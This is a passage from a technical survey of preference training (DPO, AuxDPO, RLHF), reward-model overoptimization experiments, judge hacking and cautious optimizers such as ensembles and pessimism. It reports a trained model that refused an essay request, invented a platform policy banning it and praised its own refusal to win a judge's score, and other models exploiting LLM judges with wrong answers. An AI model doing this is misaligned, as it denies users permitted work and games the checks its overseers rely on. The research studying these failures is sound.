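The same analysis led Gopalan and colleagues to a modified algorithm, AuxDPO. When $\beta$ is large, training changes the weights only slightly. The best small change depends on the reward only through its correlation, across the reference model's answers, with the shifts in log-probability that the weights can produce. Any part of the reward uncorrelated with those shifts has no effect on the RLHF solution. But it still affects the comparisons, and fitting them moves DPO away from that solution.

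AuxDPO puts the irrelevant part into a separate adjustable number $\delta$ for each answer in the dataset. It adds $\delta_w - \delta_l$ to the difference in log-ratios inside DPO's logistic function and trains the $\delta$ values together with the model. A penalty keeps them uncorrelated with the shifts that the weights can produce, so they can't absorb what the model should learn. The finished model doesn't use them.

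In the example, $\theta$ pushes A and B in opposite directions, so $\delta$ has to be the same for both. The rewards (2, 3, 1) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the model can express, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which goes into $\delta$. With $\beta = 2$ this gives $\theta = -0.25$ whichever pairs are most common, as long as the dataset includes them all. The exact solution was −0.33. The difference comes from the assumption of small changes and shrinks as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta = 10$ the approximation gives −0.050 and the exact solution is −0.053.

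Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training.

| Source of the training comparisons | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the DPO model was worse than the original at history and law, while the AuxDPO model was better at both. But IPO, another variant of DPO, beat AuxDPO in one test of the smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

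These gains fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism, since an extra number for each answer could also help by absorbing mislabelled pairs. AuxDPO did much better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter. This is more specific evidence because a model with fewer adjustable weights can express fewer rewards, which is where the theory predicts the most trouble.

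Changing the data helped even more than changing the algorithm. Switching from DPO to AuxDPO on UltraFeedback gained 12.2 points, while keeping DPO and training on MMLU-Pro comparisons gained 19.5. The data change had an advantage in this test, because its training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

### When the reward model is too small

AuxDPO is designed to reach the solution that two-stage RLHF would reach with the correct reward. But the reward model, like the policy, is a network that may be unable to express what it needs to. Shi and colleagues compared the methods under each combination of limits on the two networks, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. They also considered online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to newly labeled pairs sampled during training, often from the current model.

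| | Language model can express the best policy | Language model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can express the true reward** | RLHF and DPO are both optimal | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, and online DPO doesn't always close the gap |
| **Reward model cannot** | DPO is optimal; RLHF can do worse | Either can win; they tie if both networks can express the same rewards, and online DPO can then beat both |

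Online DPO has another advantage in this analysis because its new labels come from people's true preferences, which gives it information the other methods don't receive.

Shi and colleagues used an example to show how DPO can do worse than RLHF when only the language model is limited. The same one-weight model can illustrate it. Now A and B are both worth 1 and C is worth 0. If all pairs are equally common, the A–C comparisons push $\theta$ up exactly as hard as the B–C comparisons push it down. DPO therefore stays at $\theta = 0$, where a third of the answers are C. RLHF only has to find a policy with a high reward, not match each comparison. With a small enough $\beta$, it moves $\theta$ far from 0 in either direction, and at $\theta = 3$ the probability of C is only 5%.

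If the reward model has this limitation instead and the language model is unrestricted, DPO finds the best policy. RLHF leaves the language model unchanged, because the reward model fits the comparisons best by scoring all three answers equally.

It is not obvious which limitation is more common in practice. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model, which suggests that the reward model could be the weaker part. Shi and colleagues think the language model is more likely to fall short because its task is harder. It has to choose the first token before the rest of the answer exists, whereas a reward model scores a finished answer. The best probability for that token therefore depends on the rewards of everything that could follow.

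This difference also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The optimal probability of the first token also depends on an average over possible second tokens, which can involve all $d$ features. To reach a given accuracy, a reward model needs on the order of $k \log d$ comparisons, while DPO needs on the order of $d$. With $k = 10$ and $d = 10{,}000$, that is roughly 90 against 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The proof's assumptions somewhat favor the reward model, since its fitting method looks for rewards with few relevant features and takes the second token's parameters as known.

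In a small test using GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit ones as data became scarcer. Shi and colleagues acknowledged testing only small models.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

It is surprising that a separate reward model helps at all, because it learns only from the comparisons and so can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Using it to score new answers from the language model adds no information either. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the reward model and the language model can express the same rewards. They then ran an experiment designed to resemble this condition and found a clear difference between the two methods.

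They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for every method, so that a different loss couldn't explain the results. Ordinary DPO learned directly from human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries for each post, and used the ones with the highest and lowest scores as a new pair. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries against human-written ones. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates for the model with 1.4 billion parameters:

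| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% |
| DPO | 49.7% |
| DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% |
| Online DPO | 56.1% |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% |

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Online DPO and ordinary DPO used the same number of training steps and the same form of regularization. Nearly tripling the amount of model-generated data barely improved online DPO, so the quantity of samples was not the reason. Online training still improved a DPO model when all the original comparisons came from a narrow range of answers.

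The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn a simple reward well from limited comparisons. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. The two stages search only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. The reward model therefore adds a useful assumption, that the reward is simple, rather than new information.

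DPO can't easily make the same assumption, even though each reward corresponds to one best policy. With $\beta = 1$ and leaving out the reference model, the best policy's probability for a token $a$ after a partial answer $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } (s,a)} e^{\,r(y)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible way of finishing the answer, so $Q$ can be complicated even when $r$ is simple. DPO has to learn $Q$ from the human comparisons, whereas RLHF learns only $r$ from them and then uses reinforcement learning, which takes computation but no more human labels.

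This account predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which made writing easier. Online DPO then raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Second, they set the reward to be the overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352, slightly below ordinary DPO's 0.354.

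Both results fit the hypothesis, but they come from variants of one summarization task, and limiting answers to two words changes more than the difficulty of writing. If the hypothesis is right, much of the gain from this more elaborate training procedure comes from using the same labels to estimate the reward more accurately. Swamy and colleagues concluded that when judging is easier than writing, developers should use scarce human comparisons to train reward models.

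### Two meanings of "misspecified"

Gopalan and colleagues call DPO misspecified in the statistical sense, meaning that the functions the model can express don't include the true one. An objective can also be misspecified because it doesn't match what people want. A better algorithm can help when a language model's range of functions is limited, but it can't correct a mistaken objective and may make the result worse.

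In the first example, the comparisons imply rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for A, B and C. Suppose raters overrated B because of its confident tone, and the true values to users are 3, 2 and 1.

| Training, with $\beta = 2$ | $\theta$ | Expected reward according to raters | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 0.5 | 1.88 | 2.20 |
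| Exact maximization | −0.33 | 2.13 | 1.91 |

Replacing DPO with an exact optimizer now lowers users' true reward by 0.29, so the optimization gap is negative. AuxDPO, with a true reward of 1.93, would also leave users worse off than no training. DPO did well here only because its dataset happened to contain hardly any comparisons involving the overrated answer.

Researchers sometimes blame the algorithm for a problem in the objective. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO can reduce its loss while the model continues to favour the answer people rejected, if the reference model strongly favours that answer. In the South African example, the reference model gave Zuma 60% and Ramaphosa 40%. With $\beta = 5$, the exact solution raises Ramaphosa only to 47%, so Zuma, the wrong answer, remains more likely.

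Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are no longer equivalent in such cases. But they acknowledge that RLHF's exact solution can favour the rejected answer too, so a more faithful optimizer would arrive at the same 47%. The cause is the KL penalty, which is part of the objective. They propose changing the objective by adding a constraint that pushes the model to favour the preferred answer. They also argue that DPO's training signal weakens before the model escapes this region, which would be a problem with the optimizer.

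### What the proofs assume

Gopalan and colleagues' guarantee for AuxDPO requires unlimited comparisons, exact minimization and a $\beta$ large enough to keep the trained model close to the reference model. Many developers choose a small $\beta$ so that training can change the model more; Shi and colleagues used 0.1 in some experiments. The guarantee may therefore not cover ordinary training runs, although whether a given $\beta$ is large enough also depends on the scale of the rewards.

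The claim that two-stage RLHF can't lower the expected reward in the three-answer example depends on the reward model having learned the true reward exactly, which rules out overoptimization.

Most of these proofs also assume that a single Bradley-Terry reward explains everyone's choices, an assumption Swamy and colleagues call unreasonable when developers pool comparisons from many raters. Optimizing the objective faithfully would not correct the resulting distortion.

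The most important assumption is that the comparisons reflect the true reward. In the proofs by Gopalan et al. and Shi et al., the same function $r^*$ generates the raters' choices and measures the trained model's success. Raters in these proofs can choose inconsistently, but they can't systematically prefer a confident tone to a correct answer. The theorems therefore don't apply to the overrated answer case, in which exact optimization reduced the true reward from 2.00 to 1.91.

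## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Researchers need the true reward to measure the size of the gaps in a real language model. Asking people to judge the model at every stage of training would come close, but detecting small differences takes a great many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this problem by using a reward model in place of people.

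### A reward model as the true judge

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as their gold reward model. Its scores are the true reward by definition within the experiment. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, without the gold scores. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout. Since the optimization used only the proxy, any change in the gold score is a side effect.

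The gold model is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size is meant to reproduce that limitation.

One of the two optimization methods was PPO. The other was best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, leaving the language model itself unchanged. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers:

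| N | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A score of 0 is the starting model's average across all prompts. Between 10 and 100 samples, the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, which is overoptimization on a single question. Scores on individual questions are erratic, as the pothole example shows, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

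### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted their results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further optimization counteracts the rise. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and its data, and their values differ between the two methods. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

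Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward, because the gold reward would keep rising, as in Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed case. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were consistently better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after more text stops helping.

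For best-of-N, the horizontal axis may overstate the divergence. Gao and colleagues calculated it as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, but *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this expression as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact value levels off below the bound. If the reference model already gives the top-scoring answer 1% of the time, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 100$, or about 4.6, however large N is. The difference matters little for long answers, because they almost never repeat.

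### A stronger optimizer or a better reward

To illustrate the formula with a hypothetical best-of-N case, suppose $a = 1$ and one reward model has $b = 0.2$, while a better one has $b = 0.1$.

| $d$ | Samples needed (N) | Gold reward, $b = 0.2$ | Gold reward, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 | 2.50 |

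The gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. With $b = 0.2$, it reaches 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, then falls to 0.8 at $d = 4$ and to zero at $d = 5$. A stronger optimizer only moves the model further along this curve, so it raises the gold reward until the peak and then lowers it. Halving $b$ moves the peak to $d = 5$ and doubles its height to 2.5.

The two kinds of improvement also depend on each other. A developer who switches to the better reward model but keeps N at 1,400 gets a true reward of 1.88, which achieves half of the possible gain, and needs more optimization to get the other half. Moving from $d = 2.5$ to $d = 4$ lowers the true reward by 0.45 with the old reward model and raises it by about 0.5 with the new one, so whether the same optimizer is harmful or useful can depend on the reward it maximizes.

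All this assumes that the developer knows where the gold score peaks. Outside an experiment there is no gold score, and the proxy score rises both before and after the peak.

### What changed the curve in practice

Larger reward models lowered $b$. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size of reward model and vary only $b$. The gold reward therefore peaked later and higher as the reward model grew, and the change was smooth enough to predict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with much newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave a score without reasoning first. In general, larger proxies delayed the fall in gold reward and raised its peak, but for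 every language model trained on them, the gold reward was well below its peak by the end of training.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size that Gao and colleagues trained predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. The experiments also gave weak evidence that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimization, whether that accuracy comes from more parameters or more data.

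The larger language model did not exploit the proxy any faster than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same difference between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, though, and warned that models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy might behave differently.

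At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues later tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with their largest proxy, and none prevented the gold score from falling.

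PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization when the methods differ. The two methods' gold-score curves looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. PPO initially had the lower gold score for a given proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak. So the choice of optimizer can affect how much true reward a flawed proxy yields, even though neither method prevented the gold score from eventually falling.

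### Starting again with fresh comparisons

A developer can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons partway through, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict if $a$ and $b$ stayed the same in every round and the distances added up. Covering a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of $d/k$ gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

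The extra gain grows with $\log k$, so each round adds less than the one before. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$ and the fourth adds $0.29\,bd$.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter language model, and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Gains flattened after about three rounds, roughly consistent with the formula, but some overoptimization remained in every version tested.

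Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only those from the latest round. Restarting the language model from the reference model each round was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, strongly overoptimized models did not recover, even with a new reward model.

### Direct alignment algorithms follow the same curve

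Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions of the same log-ratios. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each, they tried seven values of the KL coefficient $\beta$. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summaries beat human-written ones.

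For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The fall often began early. With loose KL limits, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse as training continued. A model sees each comparison at most once in one pass, so repetition can't be the cause. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. Win rates fell least with IPO, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

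The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape they had found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so the result is not strong evidence for the reinforcement learning formula.

Getting better at the training task did not make the models better at summarizing. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to either the loss or the share of comparisons that the model's log-ratios ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. It is therefore unclear whether minimizing such a loss more exactly would produce a better model.

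Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the loss constrains the model. Suppose there are three possible answers and two comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss depends only on the log-ratios of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A model can achieve this by giving A and B half the probability each, or by giving both the same tiny probability and putting nearly all the rest on C, an answer that no rater has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible texts, so many such solutions exist. In a small artificial example, all three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

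In this experiment, unlike in the gold-model design, people supplied the labels and GPT-4 supplied the final scores. Some of the fall in scores could therefore come from differences between GPT-4's judgments and the raters'. But those differences could produce a fall by themselves only if they grew during training.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published one in September 2026. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget $K$. In its simplified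 form, their bound on the average gain in gold reward over the reference model is

$$\Delta \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

The exact theorem has $\log(1 + 2pM)$ in place of $\log(pM)$. It holds for every way of using the comparisons, so no reward model or optimizer can do better in this setting.

The proof deals with the two limits separately. The reference model chooses answers without regard to their reward, so the reward of its choice behaves like an ordinary normal draw. For any positive number $t$, a policy within the KL budget can then gain at most

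$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and choosing the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same relationship is what makes light-tailed errors so expensive to exploit.

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws. The expected value of the highest draw obeys the same inequality with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, which gives the other half of the bound.

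Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get close to the upper bound. With 5,000 comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among 100 answers, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked one. As the budgets grow, the method's gain comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. Under the label noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the upper bound stays the same and the method still works, although it may need more data.

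With $\sigma = 1$, the simplified bound gives these values:

| KL budget $K$ | Bound at $pM = 1{,}000$ | Bound at $pM = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

At $K = 4$, the KL budget limits the bound, so ten times the data doesn't raise it. At $pM = 1{,}000$, doubling the budget from 8 to 16 doesn't raise the bound either, because the comparisons cap it at 3.7. Ten times the data raises that cap to 4.3. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in step with $\log(pM)$, adding about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data.

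Returns to data diminish very quickly in this model. Doubling the bound from 3.7 to 7.4 would take a $pM$ of $10^{12}$, or a billion times as many comparisons. A developer who already has a large dataset can therefore expect to gain little by adding somewhat more labels of the same kind.

The bound levels off but never falls, so it doesn't explain overoptimization. It describes the best possible use of the comparisons, and a real reward model can do worse by giving high scores to answers the comparisons don't cover.

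### Testing the bound

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. They then used a fixed language model to generate 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

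If the theory is right, this peak should grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, apart from a constant. For ten versions of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, trained on different numbers of comparisons, the fits were:

| Peak gold reward grows with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The test clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for this proxy, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000. When the labels were free of noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, growth was still slow, but $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The distinction hardly matters in practice, since both formulas imply steeply diminishing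 returns.

The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the assumptions behind it. Gold rewards were not normally distributed for the prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The theory also treats answers as unrelated, so comparisons provide no information about answers they did not include. But the proxies improved the gold reward even though their training comparisons included none of the test answers, because reward models generalize from one answer to another. The theory represents this generalization only through $p$, and only roughly.

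The measured peaks are also somewhat optimistic, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best N for each proxy, and a developer without a gold model would have to guess N.

### When the gold score is wrong

In these experiments the same gold model labels the data and scores the result, so the labels are correct by definition. The shortfall from using a proxy is mostly an estimation gap. Part of it is a specification gap, because a small proxy could not reproduce a much larger gold model's scores even with unlimited comparisons. None of it comes from flaws in human judgement, because a gold model trained on raters' choices shares their biases, so outputs that satisfy those biases score as real improvements.

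Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. Their example was raters who choose an answer that only appears to match what they want. The riddle is a small illustration, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge.

A wrong gold score doesn't necessarily invalidate the rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also grades its models with a stronger judge, points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises. A bias is a problem if it changes as the model learns to exploit it.

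Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a model can exploit the gold judge itself, which gold scores alone would not have revealed. When they trained proxies to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, the gold score kept rising throughout training instead of falling. But when they read the answers, they found that a Llama 3.1 8B model, asked for an essay on habits for success, had refused, invented a platform policy banning such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. The gold judge gave the essay refusal 9 out of 9, and rewriting the judge's instructions to target the strategy did not help. GPT-4.1, a different judge with different instructions, preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

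Aouad and colleagues could not have observed anything like this, because they trained no policy. Best-of-N can only select from what the reference model already writes, and 8,192 samples correspond to a KL divergence of about 8. Their second method has the same restriction, because it reweights the same samples to match the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. Reinforcement learning can make the model produce text that the reference model would practically never write. They leave to future work whether the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule holds under policy training or with real human labels.

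Mathematics offers a way around the gold model, because the correct answer is known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school-level word problems. The reward came from another language model, which saw the problem and the solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. For comparison, Wang also ran the same algorithm with the correct answer itself as the reward. These are the results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps:

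| Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepted, before → after | Solutions that were correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| The correct answer | – | 61% → 65% |

In one solution that the largest judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Better judges limited the damage, but none detectably improved accuracy. Using the correct answer as the reward improved it by 5.4 percentage points on a larger test of 500 problems. The judges had not learned from a limited set of comparisons, so their errors belong to the specification gap rather than the estimation gap. Because the optimizer was the same throughout, the difference comes from the reward.

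The result was less clear for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Training with some judges made it much worse, but even training with the correct answer produced no detectable improvement in 150 steps, so fixing the reward was not enough to improve the model. Wang ran the correct-answer comparison only twice for each model, and both models are very small by current standards.

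## Optimizers designed to tolerate an imperfect reward

Better judges limited the damage in Wang's experiment, but developers often have no better judge to switch to. They can instead use an optimizer designed to maximize the reward cautiously, on the assumption that it is wrong somewhere. Research on such optimizers is hard to classify as work on either better optimizers or better objectives. It produces algorithms, but nobody would need them if the reward were correct. Most of them also change the preference objective, by subtracting something from the reward or replacing it with a worst case, although they add no information about what people want.

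The KL penalty is the simplest safeguard against an imperfect reward, but Gao and colleagues found that it didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty for moving towards an answer is the same whether the reward model's score for it is reliable or little better than a guess. Newer methods are designed to restrain optimization most where the reward is least certain.

### Ensembles of reward models

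An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same job. If one of them mistakenly gives a bad answer a high score, the others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which counts disagreement against an answer. Here is how they treat some invented scores from five reward models:

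| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Padded | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the sound one because of a single score of 5. The two cautious rules correct this, but all three rules rank the padded answer first because all five models overrate it.

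The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and five proxies of 44 million that differed only in random seed. One version reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-N and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% compared with a typical single proxy, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimization, but averaging the proxies did not when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the gold score considerably.

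Random label errors are a favourable test for an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used people's comparisons instead. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models for a given size and task were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models pretrained with different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately, which is expensive.

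Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, summarizers trained for quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

A simple equation shows why. Write the score from reward model $m$ as

$$r_m = r^* + b + e_m,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_m$ is an error specific to one model. If the specific errors are independent, averaging five models cuts their variance to a fifth and leaves $b$ unchanged. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal $b$ either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that suits the biased average reward.

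Models trained on the same comparisons can learn the same errors. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) therefore train several DPO-like policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers on which the policies agree (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*). This makes sampling errors easier to detect, but it can't reveal a bias present in every part of the data, and each policy learns from fewer comparisons.

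### Pessimism about what the data don't cover

Pessimism means judging a policy by the least favourable reward function that is still consistent with the comparisons:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the reward functions that fit the data about as well as the best-fitting one. If the comparisons provide little information about an answer, its reward varies widely across this set, and a policy that relies on that answer does badly in the worst case.

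*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same idea can go wrong in Nash learning. Suppose raters always prefer A to B, and C never appears in the comparisons. The policy plays against an opponent that may choose C, and in the worst case people prefer C to A. The policy therefore gives C half the time, even though there is no evidence that C is any good. Gupta and colleagues limit the opponent to answers that the data cover, and the policy then always gives A.

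P3O trains two models against each other. The language model learns to give answers that a preference model rates above those from a moving average of its earlier versions. Meanwhile, the preference model learns to rate the language model's current answers lower, with a penalty for departing from its original fit to the comparisons. PRPO does the same with an ordinary reward model in place of the preference model.

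Gupta and colleagues tested both methods on Reddit summaries, with a 770-million-parameter language model, and on an 8-billion-parameter assistant. They compared the methods with DPO, REINFORCE (a simple reinforcement learning algorithm) and Nash-EMA (a version of Nash learning without pessimism). Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the best version of each model.

| P3O's win rate against | Summaries | Assistant |
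|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 54% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% |

Nash-EMA won on the assistant task. Its answers were 40–50% longer than P3O's, and more than half of them were formatted as lists. When the judge's instructions also emphasized concise answers, P3O and PRPO clearly beat Nash-EMA. The better algorithm for the assistant therefore depends on how much users value brevity, which is a question about the objective.

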